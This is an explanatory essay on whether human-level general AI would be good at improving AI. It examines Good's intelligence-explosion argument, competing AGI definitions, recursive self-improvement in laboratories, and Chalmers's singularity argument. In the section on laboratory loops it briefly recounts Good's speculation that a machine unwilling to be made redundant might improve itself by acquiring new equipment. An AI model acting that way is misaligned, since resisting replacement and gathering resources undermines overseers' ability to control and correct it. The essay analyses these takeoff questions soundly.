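# AGI without a singularity: would human-level general AI be good at improving AI?

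## The claim that AI could improve AI, and the terms it uses

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which AI begins to improve AI, progress speeds up, and machine ability soon far exceeds human ability. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, as the computer scientist Toby Walsh recounts in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). The idea that machines could improve machines came later, from the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

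Many later writers start the process from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which humans and how many of the tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses the term for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. But the median adult cannot train a neural network, let alone find a better way to train one. An AI with human-level breadth, meaning roughly an ordinary person's competence across most cognitive tasks, would therefore match somebody who cannot do AI research, and it is not obvious why its arrival should set off a chain of improvements.

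Walsh asked what "human intelligence" means in the claim that runaway growth begins once machines pass it. It could mean some sort of average, or the intelligence of the smartest human who ever lived. These levels are far apart, and AI research requires intelligence closer to the higher one.

The puzzle does not prove that AGI would be bad at improving AI. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. An AI can be far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, a pattern known as an uneven capability profile or jaggedness. An AI that is human-level overall could therefore be excellent at AI research or unable to do it.

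### Good's argument, step by step

This puzzle does not arise in Good's own argument, because of the machine he starts from. The argument goes as follows, with his implicit steps written out.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore a better designer of machines than any human, including the humans who designed it, so it can design a machine better than itself.
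4. The better machine can do the same again, and human intelligence falls far behind.

An ultraintelligent machine would, by definition, be good at AI research. But the definition doesn't settle whether better designs are within reach or whether the gains would continue. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. Suppose, as Walsh does, that each generation improves by only half as much as the one before. If the first machine has an intelligence of 1 and the first gain is 1/2, the next gains are 1/4 and 1/8, and intelligence never exceeds 2, however many generations follow.

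The conclusion is weaker if the machine is compared with an ordinary adult instead of the cleverest human. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that matches an ordinary adult at most intellectual activities can design machines about as well as an ordinary adult can, provided that "most" includes design. This does not imply an intelligence explosion. An argument for one that starts from human-level AI needs another premise, such as the one the philosopher David Chalmers defended in 2010, that people could soon extend whatever method had produced the human-level AI.

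Good offered a separate premise to get from human-level machines to ultraintelligent ones. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since human brains are easier to make by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of only "ordinary intellectual attainments" would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. For a reader who starts from AGI, this premise matters more than Good's famous definition, but he gave no calculation for it. He estimated a machine's cost largely from its number of artificial neurons, which would make the step from ordinary to extraordinary intelligence a matter of buying more parts.

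Good's earlier writings treat the skill differently. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a small percentage more, "the baby Newton and better". People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Here the skill comes from exceptional aptitude followed by specialist training, and nothing suggests that average aptitude would be enough. In *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, Good (1951) had suggested that a machine would probably reach the threshold between inferiority and superiority to a man when it could do its own programming. That makes the ability to work on itself the test of a machine's level, so the question of whether a human-level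 machine would have this ability does not arise.

Good's predicted dates were wrong, but his argument does not depend on them. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in the 1965 paper he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built within the twentieth century.

### What improving AI involves

I. J. Good pictured a machine of artificial neurons, perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters. Today's leading systems are large neural networks that acquire their abilities by training on data. Work on them requires AI research skill, which is the ability to find and carry out changes that improve AI systems. This skill includes choosing problems, designing experiments, writing code and judging results.

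Part of the work is improving training algorithms, the procedures that adjust a network's internal values, and the design of the network itself. A standard measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* as the inverse of the training compute (computing power) that a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. They estimate that efficiency improved by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year, using a simple measure, the training time needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 at predicting text. According to Genewein and colleagues, most such gains came from many small changes, and relatively little came from rare breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models. This is relevant to the puzzle because a competent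 engineer without Newton's genius may be able to make a small change, although doing so is still well beyond the median adult.

Data is another route. Developers collect and filter human text, and increasingly they train models on material that other models have generated. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from games against itself while its design stayed fixed. The program improved through feedback but did no AI research. The people who set up the loop supplied that skill. A seed AI, by contrast, is an AI that can start a process of self-improvement because it understands its own design and can improve it.

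Researchers then test new ideas by training models with and without a proposed change and comparing them. This uses compute, and Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories often give a large part of their compute to experiments. The skill of choosing which ideas to test is called research taste. Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of it as one reason why AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) might speed up some parts of research while other parts still have to wait for people.

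Progress in AI also depends on engineering and chips. A large training run spreads over thousands of chips, and moving data between them can become the main limit on its speed. AI tools already help design chips, but manufacturing them is a physical process that faster thinking will not speed up much.

Genewein and colleagues give rough figures for how these efforts have combined over the past decade. Each year, compute per dollar grew about 1.5 times, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about three times. Together, these multiply what they call effective compute by about 11 each year, which they round down to 10. All three estimates are uncertain. An AI with excellent ideas about training algorithms would directly improve only the efficiency of algorithms, since better chips also require factories and larger budgets require investors.

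### A loop that runs through a laboratory

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. It does not require a program to rewrite its own code. Good already allowed for two forms. A machine might design a successor or, if it did not want to be made redundant, gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. Genewein and colleagues use "self" to mean only that the process feeds back into itself. They count improvement through better code and designs, better data, and a division of labour among many AI agents that frees resources for more agents.

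Cunningham and colleagues complain that the term "recursive self-improvement" is used inconsistently. In its loosest sense, it covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost every technology since the first tools. The AI company Anthropic uses a strict sense. Its *When AI builds itself* applies the term to an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds "We are not there yet". In a passage that Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes, the company says that at that point each version of its Claude model could come from the version before it, with no human involvement.

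A research organisation in which people and AI agents work together lies between the two ends. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this whole organisation, rather than a single agent, as the system that improves. The strength of the self-improvement loop then depends on how much a more capable AI raises research productivity, how much of that gain remains after the development pipeline, how long the gain takes to feed back into research, and how quickly further improvements become harder to find. The loop can continue with people heavily involved, provided they evaluate and incorporate the AI's contributions efficiently.

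*The work now within reach*, by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes one such organisation. It reports that in mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday, while people still set the priorities and judged the results. The figure is the company's own, and it measures effort rather than how much of the progress came from the agents.

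This makes the puzzle about the ordinary adult less stark. Laboratories employ people who speed up research programmes they could not run themselves, and an AI of modest ability might do the same. It is more useful to ask what share of AI research an AI can do, and what happens to the rest, than to ask for a yes or no on whether it "can do AI research".

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Research can speed up without reaching a singularity. The difference depends on the shape of the growth, which Walsh illustrates with two functions. The exponential function 2^t doubles with every unit of time. The hyperbolic function 1/(1 − t) has a mathematical singularity at t = 1, because it grows past every finite value as t approaches 1.

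| Time t | 2^t | 1/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 2.00 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | no finite value |

The two quantities differ in how long they take to double. The exponential quantity always takes one unit of time. The hyperbolic quantity takes half a unit for its first doubling, a quarter for the next and an eighth for the one after, so it doubles infinitely many times within a single unit of time. The exponential quantity grows at a constant proportional rate, whereas the hyperbolic quantity x grows at a proportional rate equal to x itself (dx/dt = x²), so its percentage growth speeds up as it gets larger. Recursive self-improvement could in principle behave like this, with more capable AI raising the rate at which AI becomes more capable.

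Exponential growth is much weaker evidence of a feedback loop than it looks. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute that developers put into the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the last decade, and growing budgets explain much of that increase. There is also no agreed scale for measuring intelligence, and Walsh notes that the shape of a curve depends on the scale, since exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic one.

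Few people expect AI capabilities to become literally infinite. Genewein and colleagues observe that growth in finite systems normally meets friction long before the singular point and bends into an S-shape. The practical question is how capable AI would become before that bend. Most writers therefore use "singularity" loosely, to mean an intelligence explosion and its outcome. In this looser sense, an intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up and soon produces superintelligence (ASI), which is AI that far exceeds humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. "Takeoff" is a more neutral word for the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above it, and a takeoff can be slow.

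### Skill, numbers and runaway progress

Good's few sentences run together three questions that need separate answers once the starting point is AGI.

*Would the AI have AI research skill?* Cunningham and colleagues offer a demanding version of this test, which requires that the AI be able to make technological improvements on its own that are at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. The cost condition matters because an AI that did a researcher's work at a hundred times the price would have the skill but change little.

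Software can be copied exactly, and the same model can run in many places at once. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AGI no better than humans at AI research would still speed the research up, through more and faster instances. But "no better than humans" could mean as good as a capable researcher, or only as good as someone who cannot do the work. A million copies of the first would amount to a very large laboratory, but it is much less clear what a million copies of the second could achieve.

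Whether an AI that is good at improving AI would produce runaway progress depends less on the AI than on how fast good ideas become scarce, how long experiments take, and how much compute there is to run them.

The three questions can have different answers. An AI might equal the best human researchers without starting an explosion, if each new gain were harder to achieve than the last. A single instance might be a mediocre researcher, while a great many of them, working quickly and checking one another's results, could advance the field faster than people had. If someone doubts the singularity because the average person cannot do AI research, that is a reason to answer no to the question about skill, but it doesn't address the other two.

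## How different definitions of AGI answer the question

Nearly every definition of AGI compares an AI with people, but definitions differ on which people, how many tasks the AI must do as well as they can, and whether it must match one person or a whole organisation. These differences determine whether a system could count as AGI and still be unable to improve AI.

### Which people the AI must match

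*On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a popular definition of AGI from Wikipedia, the "capacity to understand or learn any intellectual task that a human being can". This could mean that the AI must manage every task that at least one human can. It would then have to do AI research, since some humans do, and would have more talents than any individual who has ever lived. The definition could also mean that the AI must manage whatever a typical human can, which would not include AI research.

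People who design tests for AGI tend to compare the AI with ordinary educated adults. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Few people in either group could improve a training algorithm.

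Genewein and colleagues set the bar for AGI at the median human level, which they equate with "Competent AGI". That level comes from *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI". The two bars differ because Competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile of adults "who possess the relevant skill", not of all adults. On English writing, for example, Morris and colleagues would compare an AI only with adults who are literate and fluent in English.

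For a common skill, it makes little difference whether AGI has to match the median adult or the median adult who has the skill. If nine adults in ten can write English, the median writer among them is at the 55th percentile of all adults. But if one adult in 10,000 can do AI research, the median person who can is at the 99.995th percentile. An AI that matched that person would be as good as a typical professional, while one that matched the median adult would be useless as a researcher. Genewein and colleagues write elsewhere that they place AGI at roughly the median performance of today's humans, so they probably mean the lower standard.

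The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, sets a much higher bar. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional. FRI also specifies that the comparison is with professionals as they performed in 2025. A date is useful because people become more capable as their tools improve. Genewein and colleagues point out that without a limit of this kind, humans could hypothetically match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the work.

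### Most tasks, all tasks or an average

Suppose a definition lists N tasks and requires the AI to reach human level on at least a share q of them. The AI can then fail up to (1 − q)N tasks and still count as AGI. With 1,000 tasks and q = 90%, it can fail 100, and AI research could be one of them. The definition guarantees human-level AI research only if AI research is on the list and q = 100%.

Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of tasks an AGI must do well. They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, since individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. Under their definition, a Competent AGI could therefore match typical professionals in most fields but fail at AI research. They also require it to be able to learn new skills, but don't specify which ones.

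OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AI research is a tiny part of such work, so a system could meet this definition without doing any. The Charter also doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform. Morris and colleagues think its threshold best fits their "Exceptional AGI", at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor a share of tasks. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, who reject that approach because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions too.

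AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks about "high-level machine intelligence" instead of AGI. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, defines this term as unaided machines that "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI research is one of those tasks, so machines that meet this definition must do it better than humans.

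FRI's definition requires the AI to excel in "every primarily non-physical occupation", which includes AI research, but only on 90% of the useful non-physical tasks within each one. If the other 10% included choosing which experiments to run, AI research would still depend on human research taste.

Requiring everything on a list guarantees nothing about AI research if the list leaves it out, as the one that Hendrycks and colleagues use does. They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results, and score an AI from 0% to 100% across ten equally weighted areas:

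- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- vision
- hearing
- speed

In the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, a score of 100% means AGI. Its mathematics tasks go up to calculus, but no task involves training a neural network, because the framework tests mental abilities rather than specialised professional knowledge. The paper uses a separate term, "Recursive AI", for an AI that can do all of AI research and development without human input. It lists Recursive AI among the types of AI that can arrive before or after AGI, so by its definitions neither implies the other.

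Their definition also doesn't fully specify how independently the AI must work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition excludes autonomous agency and doesn't state whether performance that depends on prompting is enough. This is a large gap for AI research because a system that answers questions well when prompted may be unable to run a project.

Defining intelligence by an average can hide weaknesses, because strength in one area can make up for failure in another. Genewein and colleagues base their idea of intelligence on the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. Yampolskiy argued in 2021 that AI was already smarter than any human by this kind of measure, a result he called "somewhat controversial". Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their own total score could also mislead,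 because an AI could score 90% with zero for long-term memory storage and would then have a form of amnesia.

### One person or an organisation

Genewein and colleagues compare AGI with a single human and superintelligence with a very large organisation. A superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using 2010 technology, and it should take perhaps a tenth of the time. That many experts is roughly a whole research field. An AI that couldn't do AI research would therefore not count as superintelligent under this definition.

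An AI that matches the best human in every field falls somewhere between a person and an organisation. No individual is a leading chip designer, statistician and programmer, but a large laboratory can employ all three. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoid this standard, describing their AGI as the equal of one well-educated person and not "a superhuman aggregate" of everybody's knowledge and skills. Genewein and colleagues say that even a system that reached expert level, and no higher, across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

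| Definition | Exact wording | Which people | How many tasks | Unit | Must the AI have AI research skill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues, AGI | "median human-level on most 'cognitive' tasks" | All adults, on the likelier reading | Most | One person | No |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | "at least 50th percentile of skilled adults" | Adults who have the skill | Most, probably short of 100% | One person | Only if AI research is among the tasks it passes |
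| OpenAI's Charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Unspecified | Most, by economic value | Unspecified | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | "can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" | Well-educated adults | All those on a list without AI research | One person | No |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence, from *Futures of Intelligence* | "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Human workers | All | Unspecified | Yes |
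| FRI, from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* | "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation" | Professionals near the top of their field | 90% within every occupation | One professional, in each occupation in turn | Yes, for at least 90% of the job |

### Three applicants for a job at an AI laboratory

Suppose an AI laboratory is considering three AI systems for a job as a research engineer. The job is to code a proposed change to a training algorithm, train models with and without the change, judge whether the difference is real, and suggest what to try next.

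One definition of AGI is a system at the level of the median adult in every field. Such a system could understand an advertisement for a job at an AI laboratory and write a decent covering letter, but it couldn't write the code, so it wouldn't get the job. If the laboratory trained it and it learned as an ordinary adult does, after some months it might be able to launch experiments that someone else had prepared. It is much less certain that it could ever judge the results.

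Another definition requires AGI to match the median practitioner in every field. Such a system would be hired as a research engineer and perform like a typical one. It would also know as much as a typical statistician, chip designer and electrical engineer, which no human applicant does. That breadth of knowledge might help it see, for instance, that a promising change to the algorithm would run badly on the laboratory's chips.

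The last definition requires a system to equal the best human in every field. Such a system could do more than this job requires, and a laboratory that trusted it might ask it to direct the research.

All three systems are AGI under some definition. The median-adult system already meets Genewein and colleagues' definition, if they mean the median of all adults. The practitioner system is a Competent AGI, and it would probably meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition too. It doesn't meet FRI's, which requires better work than nine in ten professionals can do. The best-human system does, if it is commercially available and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It could still fail to be high-level machine intelligence if it cost more than the workers it replaced, or if it couldn't do physical work.

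A system that matches the median adult could not improve AI. One that matches a practitioner could, in the way an ordinary employee can, and one that matches the best humans could without reservation. Real systems are more uneven. One might write code as well as the best human but remember last week's experiment worse than the median adult, and a definition that requires competence at "most" tasks could count it as AGI whether or not it was useful to the laboratory.

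### Should AGI exclude most humans?

People disagree about whether "AGI" should cover a machine of ordinary human ability. Those in favor point out that humans are the standard example of general intelligence, and argue that a test most humans would fail measures expertise. "Anything a human can do on a computer" is a stricter requirement than it sounds, because human ability varies so much that meeting it would take genius in every field at once, which no person has. A bar this high also makes AGI look distant, since an AI could do everything an ordinary office worker does and still not qualify.

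Their opponents reply that the achievements people care about, such as new science, come from abilities that most humans lack. For years, writers on the dangers of AGI had very capable machines in mind, so if people now call a machine of ordinary ability an AGI, readers will expect it to have powers it doesn't have. Some of these critics would define AGI as AI that can start a singularity by turning compute into research progress without human help. Some think machines at the level of a bright professional would be enough for this, because they could work so much faster than people.

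One compromise is to define AGI by what an AI can learn instead of what it can already do. Morris and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan's version, in which AGI "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". An AI could then be an AGI before it knew anything about AI research, just as a school leaver is generally intelligent before she has a profession. This is closer to what most people mean by general intelligence, but it does little to settle whether an AGI would be good at improving AI, because most school leavers would not become good AI researchers however long they trained, and "a human" doesn't specify which human.

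Much of this dispute is about what "AGI" means. Both sides could accept two separate terms, as Hendrycks and colleagues do with AGI and Recursive AI, without giving up any of their claims. The choice of definition matters when a writer bases an argument on it.

### When the conclusion is part of the definition

Yampolskiy goes further than the critics of a low bar and argues that no human is a general intelligence. He imagines a member of the public testing a company's new human-level AI. It fails to multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number, and the company replies that most people can't do these things either. Yampolskiy reserves the term AGI for an agent that can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Humans fall short of this because narrow AI programs can already estimate a person's face from a voice recording, or recover a password from the sound of typing, and he thinks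 unaided people are unlikely ever to learn either skill. He adds that humans differ from one another in ability, and that only a tiny fraction of them can do cutting-edge research in quantum physics.

This distinction is helpful because it separates "human-level" from "general". But Yampolskiy then concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, so the debate over takeoff speed "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions". That doesn't follow. A takeoff starts at roughly human level. If "AGI" means the point where it ends, there is no gap between AGI and superintelligence, but the whole takeoff still lies between human-level AI and AGI. This definition doesn't determine whether that would take a weekend or a century.

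The proposal to call an AI an AGI only if it can start a singularity has a similar effect. The argument goes like this.

1. AGI means AI that is sufficient to start a singularity.
2. Therefore, if somebody builds AGI and lets it work, a singularity will start.

The second statement is true, but only because of the first. No evidence could count against it, since a system that failed to start a singularity would not count as AGI. Such definitions can still be useful. Critical mass, for instance, is defined as the amount of fissile material just sufficient to sustain a chain reaction, and physicists still had to work out how many kilograms that was. If AGI is defined by its ability to start a singularity, the open questions are what other abilities an AI would need to do so, whether any AI could have them, and if so, when. If good research ideas ran out quickly enough, no system would ever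 qualify, and "AGI leads to a singularity" would still be true by definition.

Milder definitions of AGI require self-improvement but not a singularity. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) defines AGI as a system that shows sustained, autonomous self-improvement, which it writes as κ > 0. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) describes three levels of AGI. Systems at the middle level can replace people in many tasks, but humans still have to help create them. Only those at the top level "can fully self-evolve without any human intervention". Both definitions settle whether AGI, or top-level AGI, could improve AI, because a system that couldn't would not qualify. But a system with κ only slightly above zero would improve very slowly, not explosively.

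Differing definitions of AGI cause the most trouble when a single argument uses two of them. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI by 2032, meaning an AI that matches an ordinary adult at most tasks. Another writer says AGI leads to a singularity, meaning by AGI any AI sufficient to start one. Both claims may be reasonable, but together they don't imply that a singularity will begin around 2032, because the AI the forecaster expects may not be able to start one.

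### Reading forecasts of AGI

FRI asked its panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which this will happen if it does. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. These medians come from separate answers, but a person who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%, half of 80%, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" is too strong a summary.

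The date also can't be used for the puzzle about the ordinary adult. An AI with human-level breadth could arrive many years before FRI's AGI, since it doesn't have to beat leading professionals. An AI that is excellent at AI research could also arrive many years earlier. FRI's definition covers every non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the occupation AI masters last, which may not be AI research. A forecaster could consistently expect AI to take over most AI research in the 2030s and FRI's AGI to arrive in 2050.

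If meeting one definition of AGI entails meeting another, a consistent forecaster should not expect the first to be met before the second. For example, machines that did every task better and more cheaply than any human worker would also meet FRI's criteria for ability and cost, so they should not be expected any earlier than FRI's AGI. The definitions from FRI and from Hendrycks and colleagues can't be ordered this way, because each includes abilities that the other leaves out. Hendrycks and colleagues test for keeping a musical rhythm and drawing circles quickly with a mouse, which many professionals never need to do at work, while FRI requires professional expertise that those tests don't cover.

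People also disagree about whether existing systems are AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at 57% of the way to AGI. *Futures of Intelligence* put the leading models of early 2026 in the "Competent" band, the level at which Morris and colleagues would start to speak of Competent AGI. Around the same time, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who recounts this in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed, partly because the model could not run a vending machine at a profit. She thinks part of the problem is that people interpret phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" very differently.

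Cotra would rather forecast a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply and robots they depend on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She expects such a population to go through an intelligence explosion, but she deliberately leaves this out of the definition, so the milestone could be reached without an explosion and her expectation could turn out to be wrong.

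*Futures of Intelligence* attributes the wide spread of public AGI forecasts almost entirely to confusion between definitions. Cotra's forecast is a good reason to doubt this. She thinks it more likely than not that by early 2036 there will be an AI population that can mine quartz, build chip factories and maintain power stations. FRI's definition requires only non-physical work, yet the median expert's date for it is well after Cotra's. Different definitions can't explain this gap, because Cotra's has more demanding physical requirements and the earlier date. She and the median expert seem to disagree about how fast AI will progress.

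## The case that human-level AI would be able to improve AI

The simplest reason to expect AGI to be good at improving AI is that people will have built it. If people can build an AI as capable as they are, it seems that this AI could build another.

### Parity with the builders

Written out, the argument goes like this.

1. Humans built the AI.
2. The AI can do whatever humans can do.
3. Therefore, the AI can build another AI like itself.

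This argument only works if "humans" means the same thing in both premises. A large group of specialists built the AI, and an AI that only matches the median adult is less capable than that group.

In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and that sixty people working at this rate for fifty years might write an intelligent program by hand, if they never had to throw anything away. John Storrs Hall adds in *Self-improving AI* (2007) that it would be hard to find sixty programmers as brilliant as Turing. An AI that only equalled an ordinary adult couldn't start the job, and one that equalled Turing and worked at his speed would, on these figures, need 3,000 years to do it alone.

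The people who build new technology also use computers to do it. Ramez Naam, a software engineer quoted in Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, gives the example of Intel, which designs its processors with large teams of people and computers. Each new generation of chips runs better simulations and design software for developing the next. Naam calls such groups superhuman intelligences because they advance technology in ways that no unaided individual could.

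The AI therefore has to equal the builders as a group, with their tools and accumulated knowledge. Some of this is easy to pass on. An AI can use the same software as its builders and read far more of the published research than any of them. It is harder to pass on what the builders never wrote down, such as which experiments failed and why, or the research taste of the people who decided what to try. An AI that had all this would be skilled at AI research, but we would then be assuming the skill that the argument was supposed to show.

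Even an AI that fully matched humans could only make its equal. Hall points out that if humans can eventually create an intellect at their own level, that intellect could do the same, but it doesn't follow that either could keep improving without limit.

A modest version of the argument holds despite these objections. A laboratory that builds an AI as capable as one of its researchers still has those researchers. Together they can do more than the researchers could alone, so the next system should come a little sooner or be a little better. This is a good reason to think that an AI at the level of a typical practitioner would help improve AI, though it doesn't show that the help would be large.

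### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the case for an intelligence explosion in more detail than Good had, and started from a much less capable machine. He uses three terms:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

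The argument has three premises.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ from three premises, which he calls equivalence, extension and amplification. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" within decades, and he attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a ban. He avoids defining a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make the conclusion almost trivial.

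The extension premise says that AI as intelligent as an average person will lead to AI more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. Chalmers argues for it using the idea of an "extendible method", a method of producing AI that can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. He expects that an extendible method will produce the first AI, that "we" will soon be able to extend it, and that extending it will produce AI+. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain in software may not be extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

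In this argument, human researchers can do all the extending. The first AI could be hopeless at AI research, or switched off, and the people who made it could still make a better one. Chalmers can therefore answer the puzzle about the ordinary adult, but only because the AI's own research skill doesn't matter yet.

| Premise | Start | End | Who does the work | Must the AI have AI research skill? |
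|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | No human-level AI | AI | Human researchers | No |
| Extension | AI | AI+ | Human researchers, perhaps with help from the AI | No |
| Amplification | AI+ | AI++ | The AI systems | Yes |

Walsh doubts that extending a method would be easy. In 2016 he argued that progress in learning algorithms had been neither especially rapid nor easy, and that deep learning's recent successes had come largely from bigger networks and more data. But using bigger networks and more data is one way to extend a method, so his explanation supports Chalmers's premise. The algorithms have also improved a great deal since 2016, if the efficiency estimate from Cunningham and colleagues is right.

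A better objection to the extension premise is that it doesn't follow from Chalmers's definition of an extendible method, as he says it does. The definition only guarantees systems more intelligent than the first one, while AI+ must be more intelligent than every human. If the first AI is of average human intelligence, people could improve it a good deal without reaching AI+. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit, and Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that a small, finite extension is enough. That is plausible if the first AI is already close to the best humans, but if it is only average, the extension has to cover the entire difference between a person who can't do AI research and the best researcher in the world.

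### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's argument first relies on machines being good at AI research in the amplification premise, because from AI+ onwards the machines design their own successors. He supports this premise with the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Chalmers also gives a version that doesn't depend on general intelligence. It needs only one ability that amplifies itself, and he suggests programming. Let G(x) measure how good a system x is at this ability, and let G′(x) be the highest value of G among all the systems that x could create. The thesis then says that, whenever a is better than b,

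G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

Suppose people create a system, AI₁, that is δ times as good as they are, with δ greater than 1. By the thesis, the best system AI₁ can create is at least δ times as good as the best system people can create. People can create AI₁, so AI₁ can create a system at least δ times as good as itself. The same reasoning applies to that system, and after n generations the ability has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. A hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations if each is 10% better than the last, and seven if each is twice as good.

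The chain must start with a system that is better than its builders at the ability G, and G has to be something like programming or AI design. Being as broadly capable as a human isn't enough. Chalmers contrasts Turing, who designed a computer, with an average human, who would design "nothing of importance", even though he regards the difference in their design ability as relatively small. He offers this as evidence that small gains in ability lead to large gains in what a designer produces, and it is a reasonable example of that. But it also implies that an AI equal to an average human would design nothing of importance.

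Chalmers allows that an intelligence explosion could in principle start from a system far below human level overall, provided the system could improve itself or design better ones. He isn't sure such systems are possible, but if they are, an explosion could begin before AGI exists.

Chalmers lists several ways in which the proportionality thesis could fail. There might be an upper limit on intelligence, each gain might be smaller than the last, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. The last possibility matters most if "intelligence" is an average over many tasks, because a high average can hide weak design ability. Chalmers replies that his argument only needs intelligence and design ability to increase together in one type of system that people can build, provided its successors are of the same type.

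A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks suggested a parody of Good's argument that shows how heavily the argument relies on proportionality. A superteacher is someone whom we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. In his reply to critics, Chalmers says it isn't clear that we can train a superteacher, or that the pupils of a teacher who is 10% better will themselves teach 10% better. He suggests that the limits of the pupils' brains may cause diminishing returns.

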